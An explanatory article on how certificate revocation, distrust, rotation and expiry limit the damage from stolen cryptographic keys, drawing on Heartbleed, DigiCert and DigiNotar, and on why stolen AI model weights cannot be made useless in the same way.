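# Revocation and rotation after key theft, and why stolen model weights cannot be revoked

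## Keys, the parties that check them, and model weights

Revocation and rotation are ways of recovering from the theft of a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets its holder sign messages, log in to computers or read encrypted data. The owner can seldom undo the theft, because the thief has a copy and can make more. But the owner can usually make the stolen key useless by replacing it with a new one and having browsers, servers and card readers stop accepting the old one. Banks, software companies and governments have done this for decades, with uneven results. Developers of artificial intelligence now guard another kind of secret, the weights of their models, and it is a newer question whether they could do anything comparable after a theft.

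### One visit to a website

The draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opens by comparing a key to the combination of a safe. A safe, however strong, gives no protection against someone who knows the combination.

In the simplest arrangement, both parties use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so they have to share it beforehand. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of numbers. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. With pairs made for encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key on present computers, though NIST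 expects future quantum computers to break the older algorithms.

When a customer opens her bank's website, the bank's server sends her browser a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name (here the bank's web address), valid until a stated date. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature on certificates browsers and operating systems accept. Before signing, the authority must satisfy itself that the applicant controls the name. The browser carries a list of these authorities and their public keys, so it can check the signature on the spot. Usually the authority's main key, the root, signs a certificate for a second key, and that second key signs the bank's certificate. The browser also checks the dates and compares the name in the certificate with the address it was trying to reach.

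So far the browser has established only that the certificate is genuine. Certificates are public, so anyone can download the bank's and present it. The server therefore has to show that it holds the matching private key by signing data specific to this connection. The browser checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. A recording of an earlier visit would fail because the data differ every time. The browser and server also exchange public values from which each computes the same temporary key, without sending the key itself. They use this key to encrypt the rest of the visit.

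The browser here is the verifier, the person, program or device that checks a key, signature or token before relying on it. Suppose a thief copies the private key from the bank's server. The bank's own copy keeps working, so the bank may not notice the theft. The thief can imitate the bank's site, present its certificate and produce every signature the browser requires. He still has to redirect the customer's traffic to his own machine, for example by tampering with a café's wireless network, but once he does, her browser will treat his site as the bank's.

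### What revocation changes

The stolen key is useful to this thief only because browsers accept it, and other people can change what browsers accept. Revocation changes what verifiers accept, but it does not retrieve the key or destroy the thief's copy.

The glossary of the NIST guideline distinguishes destroying a key from revoking it. Destroying a key means removing all traces of it so that nobody can recover it by physical or electronic means. Everyone who holds a copy has to take part, which a thief will not do. Revocation is only a notice to the affected parties to take the key out of use before its planned life ends. Under the guideline, suspicion of theft is enough to move a key into the "compromised state".

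A revocation notice has no effect on a verifier that has not received it or that ignores it. The exposure window runs from the theft until verifiers stop accepting the stolen key, including the time before the owner notices the theft.

People often use the four terms for recovery loosely. Revocation means telling verifiers to refuse a key or certificate before it expires. Distrust means removing a certificate authority from the list that verifiers accept, so that they reject its certificates. Rotation means putting a new key or credential into use and invalidating the old one. Replacement means exchanging physical tokens or devices for new ones because their built-in keys are no longer safe.

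These remedies differ in who has to act. To revoke a certificate, the bank can only ask the certificate authority, which issues the notice, and every browser then has to obtain it and act on it. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide whether to distrust an authority; the bank has no vote, although it must then find a new authority. Rotation is mostly the owner's work, and it is fastest when the owner is also the verifier. A company that issues passwords for its own database can change one and refuse the old one in the same minute. A website has less control, because putting a new key on the bank's server does not stop the thief from presenting the old certificate, which browsers may keep accepting until it expires or the authority revokes it. Replacement requires the most people to act, since the issuer has to make and ship the new tokens and each holder has to start using theirs.

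### Secrets that prove, conceal or work

A remedy that acts on verifiers can help only where there is a verifier, so it matters what a secret is for.

Many secrets prove identity, including websites' private keys, passwords, the access tokens that programs present to one another, and the keys inside staff badges. NIST distinguishes identity authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which grants permission to do something. It gives the example of a person who shows credentials and then receives a key to a locked room. In both cases, the secret gives access only because a person or machine accepts it, so an old badge stops working once the building's owner changes the locks.

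Other secrets conceal data. A thief who has both an encrypted file and its decryption key can decrypt the file on his own computer, without anyone else accepting the key. The owner can encrypt future files with a new key, but the thief can still decrypt the files he already has. The same key can be used both to prove identity and to conceal data. Some older web servers, for example, decrypt with the same private key that identifies them, so whoever steals it can impersonate the server and decrypt what was encrypted for it.

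Some secrets, such as a company's unpublished software or a model's weights, do useful work themselves. Anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run them, and no third party has to accept anything.

### Kerckhoffs's rule

Owners can throw a key away because of a design decision that is older than computers. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic statement of it in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article published in a French military journal in January 1883. He listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use to communicate with each other indefinitely. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

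Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of a system, its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and not to the key. He was writing against the French army's code dictionary, which replaced words and phrases with groups of numbers or letters and protected nothing once the enemy had a copy. He saw no need to suspect anyone of treachery. If many officers carried the book, the army could lose it in any engagement that one of them fought in, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could have it. He also cited a case from Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries might even copy.

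Modern cryptography adopted the rule. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives its current form, which is that a system's security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public. He also reads the second and third requirements more broadly, to mean that any secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

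Keys are easy to abandon because designers have kept everything that is hard to replace out of the secret. The algorithm is in a published standard, anyone can have the software, and the key itself is a randomly generated number that contains no knowledge about the world. A common size for a web server's key is 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes, which is less than two text messages. A bank that discards one loses no software, customers or data, and its server can make another in seconds. Most of the work after a key is stolen is in reaching the verifiers.

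Kerckhoffs took the difficulty of changing keys seriously. Some of his contemporaries argued that a fairly weak cipher would do, since wartime orders need secrecy for only three or four hours and an army can always change the key. He agreed that armies must be able to change keys, but he called this "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, which nobody should count on through a long campaign. A besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him may stay sensitive for more than a day. And once the enemy has broken one dispatch, he can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key, while officers elsewhere go on sending them. Browsers that have not received a revocation notice create the same problem, because they go on accepting the stolen key.

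### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, passes through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and comes out as a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, uses the word for all of a model's learnable parameters, including the constants it adds as well as the factors it multiplies by.

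Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and computes an error, *L*. For each weight *w* it then works out how a small change would alter the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

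Here *η* sets the size of the step. Over a very large body of text, these small shifts produce a set of numbers that predicts well. Further rounds of training adjust the same numbers so that the model follows instructions and solves problems. When training ends, the developer saves the numbers to files.

RAND put leading models at terabytes of storage, and a single terabyte is about four billion times the length of the bank's 256-byte key. RAND also cited an estimate of thousands of processor-years of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4, and reported training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Reproducing such weights without stealing them requires the computing, the training data and the developer's technical improvements. According to RAND, a thief who already has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the plan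 of the calculation, and the computing to run the model, estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is far smaller than the weights, harder to keep secret, and perhaps possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of model weights with the theft of another kind of AI developer's secret, a method. A thief who has the weight file can immediately run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. A thief who has the method still needs computers, data and engineers to apply it, but can then use it on one model after another. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published would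 have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

Customers of a commercial model usually don't receive the weights. They send text to the developer's servers with an access token, and the servers return an answer. The token is a secret that proves identity, and the developer can refuse it like any other. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

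Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher's apparatus, which enciphers messages and can be public, from its key, which is secret and does nothing by itself. This distinction is hard to find in weights that a developer keeps private, because they are secret but also produce the model's output when given hardware and ordinary inference code (the program that carries out the calculation). The closest parallel in his 1883 article is the code dictionary, which Kerckhoffs wanted the army to give up, and which did the translating but also had to stay hidden.

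## Revoking a certificate

A bank that learns a thief has copied its server's private key reports the theft to the certificate authority that signed its certificate. It can usually do this through its customer account or the software that renews its certificates. Outsiders can also report a stolen key, and can prove it is compromised by signing a message with it. The authority must then revoke the certificate within 24 hours under industry rules.

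The authority revokes a certificate by adding an entry to a certificate revocation list (CRL), which it signs and publishes. It cannot change the certificate itself, because the thief already has a copy with a valid signature. The entry gives the certificate's serial number, the time of revocation and sometimes a reason, such as "key compromise". APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that this entry is the only record that the certificate is no longer good. Authorities must never delete an entry, because that would undo the revocation. An owner who wants browsers to trust them again has to get a new certificate.

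Nearly every certificate contains the web address of the list where it would appear if revoked. A browser can download the list, check the authority's signature and look for the certificate's serial number. But each list covers many certificates, so the browser has to download a large file to check just one. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) mentions an Apple list of more than 76 MB. To avoid repeated downloads, browsers may keep a list until it expires, and the median list was valid for seven days. If a customer's browser downloaded a seven-day list on Monday and the bank's certificate was added on Tuesday, the browser could go on accepting the stolen key until the following Monday.

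### Asking about one certificate

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the long download. The browser sends the details of one certificate to a server that answers on the authority's behalf, and gets back a short signed reply. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) lists the possible replies as "good", "revoked" and "unknown", where "unknown" means the server has no information about the certificate.

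This slows connections and reduces privacy. *CRLite* (2025), an announcement by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, reports a median delay of 100 milliseconds for connections that have to wait for a reply. The authority also learns from the request which site the customer is about to visit. Browsers typically send the request unencrypted, so anyone on the network between the browser and the authority can read it too.

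With OCSP stapling, the bank's server fetches the signed reply and sends it to the browser with the certificate. The browser makes no separate request, so the authority learns nothing about the customer. But server operators must set up stapling, and in 2015 only 3 to 5 percent of certificates were on servers that supported it.

### Soft-fail

In the café example, the thief has redirected the customer's browser to his own machine. The bank has already revoked the certificate, and the browser sends an OCSP request that would reveal this. But the request travels over the café's network, where the thief discards it. After a short wait without a reply, the browser accepts the certificate and shows the customer her bank's login page.

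Soft-fail means accepting a certificate when its revocation status is unavailable. A soft-fail check catches a stolen certificate when the thief can't interfere with the customer's other traffic. But a thief who can redirect her to a false site can often block the status request too, so the check adds almost no protection against him.

Browser makers knew this and chose soft-fail anyway. The alternative is to refuse every certificate whose status is unavailable. A browser that did this would lock users out of working websites whenever a status server broke down, and anyone who could knock an authority's status server offline could make its customers' websites unreachable. According to Larisch and colleagues, the makers judged that too many connections would fail. Several had largely given up on online checks by 2015. Chrome made them only for "extended validation" certificates, a small class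 for which authorities investigate the applicant more closely, and no major mobile browser made them at all.

Stapling alone does not fix this, because the thief controls the server that the browser is talking to. He can leave the staple off, and the browser then falls back on a request that he can block. The Must-Staple extension closes this gap by adding an instruction to the certificate to refuse any server that does not provide a staple. The thief cannot remove the instruction without invalidating the authority's signature. However, he may have saved a "good" reply from before the revocation, which he can staple until it expires. Larisch and colleagues found that such replies had a median life of four days. Must-Staple also protects only owners who requested it when they got the certificate, before the theft.

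### Lists that browsers already hold

A thief cannot block a check that the browser makes against data on its own disk. Since 2013, Google has distributed such data to Chrome users as CRLSets, daily selections from the authorities' lists. According to Mozilla, recent CRLSets take up about 600 kB and hold 35,000 of some four million revocations, or about 1 percent.

That percentage probably makes CRLSets look worse against theft than they are, because most revocations are administrative, for example when a company changes its name or stops using a server. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites a message from a Chrome engineer saying that CRLSets have included revocations with the reason "key compromise" since the second quarter of 2024, and that Chrome should block those certificates within 24 to 48 hours. Schanck counted 28,575 such revocations across the web on 16 October 2024,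 and that day's CRLSet had 28,669 entries. The similar totals suggest that the CRLSet covered most of the keys that owners had reported as stolen.

Roughly half of all revocations have no stated reason, and Mozilla believes that some of these involve security problems the owner preferred not to disclose. It concludes that a browser has to check every revocation, since nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. This is difficult because of the amount of data. The authorities that Firefox accepts publish about three thousand revocation lists, which total 300 MB and change constantly.

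### A filter cascade by hand

Larisch and colleagues designed CRLite, which Mozilla has since rebuilt, to compress lists of revoked certificates. It relies on certificate transparency logs, the public records to which authorities submit the certificates they issue. These logs let Mozilla list practically every certificate a browser might encounter, so it can check the compressed data for mistakes before sending it out.

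Suppose only ten certificates exist, numbered 1 to 10, and authorities have revoked 3 and 4. Mozilla starts with five empty boxes, numbered 0 to 4. It divides each revoked number by 5 and ticks the box that matches the remainder, in this case boxes 3 and 4. A certificate whose box is empty is certainly not revoked, which clears 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10. But 8 also leaves a remainder of 3, and 9 a remainder of 4, so these two valid certificates look revoked.

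Mozilla finds both errors by trying all ten numbers, and stores 8 and 9 in another row, which has four boxes. Divided by 4, they leave remainders of 0 and 1. The revoked certificate 3 leaves 3, and box 3 is empty, so it is not one of the errors and must be revoked. Certificate 4 is also revoked, but it leaves 0, as 8 does. Mozilla therefore stores 4 in a last row of three boxes, where its remainder is 1. Certificates 8 and 9 leave 2 and 0 there, so the row distinguishes them from 4 and the cascade can stop.

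| Level | Boxes | Certificates stored | Boxes ticked | Certificates matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8, 9 | 0, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | none |

A browser checks a certificate against these three rows from the top down and stops at the first empty box. The certificate is valid if that box is at level 1 or 3. It is revoked if the box is at level 2, or if there are ticks at all three levels. Certificate 8 has ticks at levels 1 and 2 and an empty box at level 3, so the browser accepts it. Certificate 4 has ticks at all three levels, so the browser refuses it.

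The answers are reliable only for the ten certificates that Mozilla tested. A new certificate with the number 13 would leave remainders of 3, 1 and 1. Each remainder would match a tick, so the certificate would look revoked even though nobody had revoked it. Firefox therefore first checks whether the logs used to build its data covered the certificate, and uses another method if they did not.

Using twelve boxes for ten certificates saves nothing, since a yes or no for each would take only ten. The method saves space when revoked certificates are rare, because the first row then needs space only in proportion to the number of revoked certificates and still clears nearly all the others. The actual 2017 design used the same levels with Bloom filters, which scramble each number in several ways and tick several boxes for it.

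### CRLite's size and coverage

The 2017 prototype needed a first download of 10 MB and daily updates of 580 kB. As the web grew, so did the download. By mid-2024 Mozilla's version was about 18 MB, with a new copy roughly every ten days, and Mozilla had by then never turned it on for all Firefox users.

Schanck's replacement, which he calls a clubcard, has two levels and treats each issuer's certificates as a separate block. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's system tracked 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones, and stored their status in 7.0 MB, or about six and a half bits per revoked certificate.

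The figure is lower than it should be if revocations fell at random. To single out any *r* items from *n*, when every selection is equally likely, takes about

*n* · *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For Mozilla's numbers, this gives about 71 million bits, or nearly 9 MB. But some authorities revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, and an encoding that uses this difference can be smaller. Schanck calculated a minimum of 6.31 MB with a separate block for each issuer, and the clubcard came within 11 percent of that.

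A mass revocation could undo some of the gain. Schanck considered an authority with 180 million live certificates that normally revokes one in a thousand. Its share of the clubcard is about 0.29 MB. If it suddenly had to revoke half its certificates, that share would grow to 25.4 MB, and every Firefox user would have to download it.

Schanck first tried the new version on users of Firefox Nightly, the test edition. It handled about 93 percent of their revocation checks. Another 5 percent involved certificates the data didn't cover, probably new ones and ones from companies' private authorities, and 2 percent came from users who had not downloaded any of the data. Mozilla then turned CRLite on for all desktop Firefox users, starting with version 137 in 2025. Each user downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and an update every 12 hours, for an average of 300 kB a day.

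The café attack works much less well against these users. The thief can stop the browser from getting a new update, but the laptop already has the earlier ones. He would have to attack in the hours between the revocation and the customer's next update, or keep control of her connection for longer. Chrome users have similar protection if the bank's certificate is in the CRLSet.

Online checks are disappearing. Authorities no longer have to offer OCSP. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Mozilla removed OCSP checks for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142. Stapling is disappearing too, because a server cannot staple a reply that the authority no longer signs.

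### Expiry in place of revocation

Every certificate has an expiry date, which browsers can enforce without contacting anyone else. A thief cannot block this check or change the date. Many certificates stop being valid only when they expire. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) placed test domains with four hosting platforms that generate and keep their customers' private keys, then moved the domains elsewhere. All four platforms kept serving the old certificates until they expired, and none revoked one. The sample is small and the platforms are unnamed, but the former customers had no key of their own to withdraw, so they depended entirely on the expiry date.

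If browsers ignore revocation, the exposure window is whatever remains of the certificate's life. Call the lifetime *L* and the day of the theft *t*. The thief can use the key for *L* − *t* days, and if the theft is equally likely to fall on any day from 0 to *L*, the average is

(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2.

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. Let's Encrypt offers optional certificates that last about six days.

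| Longest lifetime | For certificates issued | Mean exposure if browsers ignore revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | before 15 March 2026 | 199 days |
| 200 days | from 15 March 2026 | 100 days |
| 100 days | from 15 March 2027 | 50 days |
| 47 days | from 15 March 2029 | 23.5 days |
| 6 days | by choice of the site owner | 3 days |

These averages somewhat understate how long a thief can use a stolen key. A thief who can choose when to steal it will do so just after a renewal and get nearly the whole lifetime of the certificate. Careful owners also renew early. If they replace a certificate after two-thirds of its life, its key is on the server only during that time, so a thief who steals it then has two-thirds of the lifetime left on average, or about 31 days out of 47.

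Working revocation can shorten the exposure, but only if somebody notices the theft. Suppose a thief copies the key on day 30 of a 200-day certificate, the bank discovers it 20 days later, the authority takes a day to act and the browser gets its update half a day after that. The key is exposed for 21.5 days, against 170 if browsers ignore the revocation. With a six-day certificate, the stolen key would have become useless about two weeks before the bank discovered the theft. Short lifetimes therefore help most when a theft leaves no trace, because the owner has no reason to report it.

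Short-lived certificates help only if each renewal comes with a new key and the thief has lost his access to the server. Otherwise he either keeps a working key or copies the next one. Expiry also doesn't protect traffic that he recorded earlier and can decrypt with the key. Nobody can replace certificates every few days by hand, so the owner has to automate renewal and depend on it. If a certificate authority is out of action for a week, a site with six-day certificates goes down.

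### What site owners did after Heartbleed

In April 2014, a large part of the web had reason to replace its keys at the same time because of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software that many web servers use. A browser or server can test a connection by sending a short message for the other side to return. The sender also states the message's length, which OpenSSL failed to check. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. By repeating this, the attacker might collect passwords or the server's private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so server owners could not find out whether anyone had attacked them this way.

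Some engineers hoped that private keys would be too hard to extract. Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for other firms, put up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to steal its key. Someone succeeded the same day, according to *Revoke the time is nigh* by Netcraft, a British company that surveys the web. Netcraft counted more than 500,000 certificates that urgently needed to be replaced.

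The owners of those certificates had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate for a new key, and have the old one revoked. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many did. They scanned the entire internet roughly weekly from October 2013 to the end of April 2014 and picked out the valid certificates of the million most popular websites. To identify servers that had been vulnerable but were now repaired, they looked for an unusual combination of optional features that indicated the affected versions of OpenSSL. This method recognised 98 percent of 8,651 servers that another team had found to be vulnerable.

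Zhang and colleagues found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have taken. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced 26.7 percent of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13 percent. Many owners seem to have thought that a new certificate was enough. They left the old certificate unrevoked in 60 percent of the replacements that the researchers attributed to Heartbleed. In another 4.1 percent, the new certificate used the same key as the old one, so it gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

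Two other counts gave different figures. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) also reports scans of the million most popular sites, beginning two days after the announcement. Only about 10 percent of vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within the following month, and 14 percent of those kept the same key. The scans missed sites that had repaired their software in the first two days, whose owners were probably the most careful, and this may explain some of the gap. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* reports that 14 percent of affected sites had replaced the certificate, changed the key and revoked the old certificate. In all three counts, most owners of exposed keys left them in use.

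The authorities caused little of the delay. When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the revocation lists, the authorities had signed 95 percent of them within the previous 24 hours, so a prompt request could have taken effect within a day. Revocations fell sharply every weekend, even in the weeks just after the announcement, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act.

Even owners who did everything right depended on browsers to act on the revocation. Owners had more than 80,000 certificates revoked in the first week, but Mutton (2014) warned in *Certificate revocation* that the way major browsers checked for revocation could still leave users open to impersonation. Certificates also lasted longer then. Of those that owners had replaced but not revoked, a fifth were valid for at least two more years, and some were valid into 2020. Under today's 200-day limit, they would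 all have expired before the end of 2014.

Mass revocation was expensive for the authorities as well. Every revoked certificate makes a list longer, and every browser that checks that list has to download all of it. Schanck cites a Cloudflare estimate that the revocations after Heartbleed added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

### DigiCert's 24 hours

Ten years later, the certificate authority DigiCert had to revoke about 83,000 certificates at once. It told the affected customers on 29 July 2024 and gave them roughly a day to install new ones.

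The cause was a validation error, not theft. Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert sometimes had the applicant prove control of a domain name by publishing a random value in the domain's DNS records. The rules required an underscore before the value so that nobody could mistake it for the name of a real machine, but some of DigiCert's systems had omitted the underscore for several years. There was no sign that anyone had obtained a false certificate as a result. But the CA/Browser Forum's rules require revocation within 24 hours for faulty validation, just as they do for a stolen key, and browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority that disregards the rules.

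Some customers could not act that fast. Alegeus, an American company that runs health-benefit accounts, obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah that barred DigiCert from revoking its certificates. Operators of other important services also asked for more time, and DigiCert gave those in exceptional circumstances until 3 August. The delay did little harm because, as far as anyone knew, no one had stolen the keys. If someone had, the thief would have had those extra days to use them.

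## Withdrawing trust from a certificate authority

DigiCert could revoke 83,000 certificates within days because it knew which ones they were. In 2011, the Dutch authority DigiNotar did not know which certificates to revoke after an intruder broke into its network and created certificates for about fifty names, including Google, Skype and the CIA, without the owners' request. He signed them with DigiNotar's own keys, which were in a hardware security module, a device built to prevent keys from being copied out. The intruder didn't need to copy the keys because he could make the module sign for him.

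DigiNotar first revoked the false certificates one by one. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the Dutch security company Fox-IT, reports 128 revocations on 19 July, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. DigiNotar missed a certificate that was valid for any address ending in google.com and whose serial number did not appear in the issuing system's records. In August someone used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder made it.

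An authority can put a certificate on a revocation list only if it knows the serial number. DigiNotar's OCSP server had the same weakness, because under the standard of the time it returned "good" for any number that nobody had revoked, even one missing from its records. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for every number not on a list of known valid certificates.

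Even this could have missed some false certificates. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) warned in *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report, that the intruder might have copied genuine certificates, keeping the serial numbers and dates but changing the public key. The server would have reported such a copy as "good" because the serial number belonged to a real customer's certificate. Nobody could rule this out, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with their logs. Fox-IT concluded that no certificate from the affected authorities was reliable any more, and that software makers had to remove those authorities from their trust lists.

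### Root stores

A root store is the list of certificate authorities that a browser or operating system trusts. Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple each control one. An authority needs a place on these lists to sell certificates to public websites. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) warns that visitors may see error pages if a site's certificate comes from an authority that neither Chrome nor the user's own settings accept. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says that an authority must offer Chrome's users benefits that exceed the risk of keeping it on the list.

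The ability to withdraw trust gives a few companies a lot of power over others. In the comments under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), a reader complained that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and punishing DigiNotar's innocent customers. He suggested having a competent authority run DigiNotar temporarily instead. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that a new operator could do nothing about the unknown number of false certificates already in circulation. He conceded that the customers had done nothing wrong, but thought leaving DigiNotar in place would put far more people at risk.

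Removal reaches devices through software updates, which can take days or weeks. In 2011, Windows Vista and later versions checked Microsoft's list every seven days, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*, while Windows XP had a fixed list that only a security patch could change. Firefox users had to install a new version of the browser. Updates can also contain mistakes. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Fix for Flawed DDL Update* (2011) reported that some versions of a DigiNotar update left out certificates that Microsoft had blocked earlier, so Microsoft had to reissue it.

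Deleting DigiNotar's root was not enough, because other authorities, including Entrust, had signed certificates for some of DigiNotar's keys, a practice called cross-signing. A browser without DigiNotar's root could still accept a DigiNotar certificate by following its signatures to Entrust's root. Mozilla's developers worked through the problem in a public bug report, *Dis-trust DigiNotar root certificate* (2011), and wrote code that searched the whole chain of certificates for DigiNotar's name. A week later, Mozilla announced in *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) that Firefox would also explicitly distrust the root and several of the certificates beneath it.

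Removing a certificate authority from a root store ends trust in it only by default. Since Chrome 127, a company can restore that trust on its own computers by installing the authority's root certificate, as Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explains. This keeps internal systems running, but if a thief has the authority's key, those computers will still accept certificates signed with it.

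### How the Netherlands replaced DigiNotar

The browser makers began to act on 29 August 2011, the day after an Iranian user posted a Chrome warning about the false Google certificate. Mozilla said DigiNotar had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling it, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla had been more lenient with Comodo, a larger authority that had a similar break-in that March. Comodo had reported its false certificates immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only those.

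DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government's PKIoverheid system. The government's computer emergency team believed the intruder had not reached this part of the business, so at the government's request Mozilla exempted those certificates from its first update. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder on the server that issued them. On 3 September the government withdrew its assurance about the certificates and had a director appointed to run DigiNotar on behalf of the state, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

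The government no longer trusted DigiNotar but could not shut it down immediately, because government computers used its certificates to communicate with one another automatically. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, said that withdrawing the certificates at once would disrupt or block this traffic, according to the trade magazine CIO. The government moved to other authorities in stages, starting with its websites. It had taken over the management of DigiNotar's certificates to watch for abuse in the meantime, according to the American security training organisation SANS (2011), which summarised the official statement. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) cited a newspaper report that most of the government's sites had nearly gone offline.

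Microsoft was preparing an update that would block every authority DigiNotar owned or managed. At the Dutch government's request, it delayed the update in the Netherlands by one week so that government systems would keep working, though Dutch customers could install it by hand (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). On Windows Vista and later, the delay probably did little harm, because Microsoft had already removed the two roots behind most of the false certificates. Windows XP still had its old list of trusted roots, so Dutch XP users who relied on automatic updates went on accepting the false certificates for another week.

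A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 22 days after the first browser makers had acted. None of its government certificates had been revoked by then. DigiNotar's administrators revoked them on 28 September and most of the remaining public certificates on 1 November. They left the tax administration's certificates in place because it had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

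The security company VASCO had bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for €10 million, according to VASCO's *Acquisition DigiNotar* (2011). That October, VASCO (2011) expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million, excluding any legal claims against it. It gave up the certificate business but kept DigiNotar's intellectual property, and quarterly revenue in the rest of the company rose 57 percent from the year before. An Amsterdam court later found that DigiNotar's previous owner had not taken all reasonable steps to secure its systems, and ordered that owner to repay the €3.7 million VASCO had paid for the shares, as the Dutch legal news site Advocatie reported. These sums exclude what the government and other customers spent on replacing their certificates.

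### Distrust from a cut-off date

Immediately removing a certificate authority affects honest customers as much as the thief, because their websites stop working until they get new certificates. Browser makers can instead choose a cut-off date and refuse only certificates issued after it. Existing customers can keep their certificates until they expire and buy the next ones from another authority.

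It is hard to establish when an authority issued a certificate, because the authority itself writes the certificate's start date. Mozilla relied in part on this date in 2011, when Firefox let users click past the warning for a DigiNotar certificate dated before 1 July, but not for most of those dated later. Veditz told a reader that the dates in this attack seemed reliable, but that the intruder could "definitely forge" them if he had made himself a signing certificate, which lets its holder issue further certificates. A thief with a copy of the authority's own key could also forge the dates, so a cut-off based on the start date would not stop him.

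The Certificate Transparency logs that CRLite relies on also supply a date that the authority does not set. Other organisations run most of these logs. When the authority submits a certificate's contents before issuing it, each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which records the submission time and commits the log to adding the certificate soon. The log signs the SCT with its own key, and the authority normally includes it in the finished certificate. Chrome rejects public certificates without these timestamps. Each log also publishes a short fingerprint computed from all its entries, so outsiders can tell if its operator later changes or deletes one.

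Chrome can compare the logs' timestamps with a cut-off date. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 31 July. On 10 August, a thief with the authority's key signs a false certificate for a bank and dates it 1 July. If he submits it to the logs, they timestamp it 10 August and Chrome refuses it. Chrome also refuses it if he doesn't submit it, because it then has no timestamps. He can't reuse the timestamps from the bank's real certificate, because the log's signature covers the entire contents, including the public key. Requiring certificates to be logged would also have exposed the lookalike certificates that worried Fox-IT.

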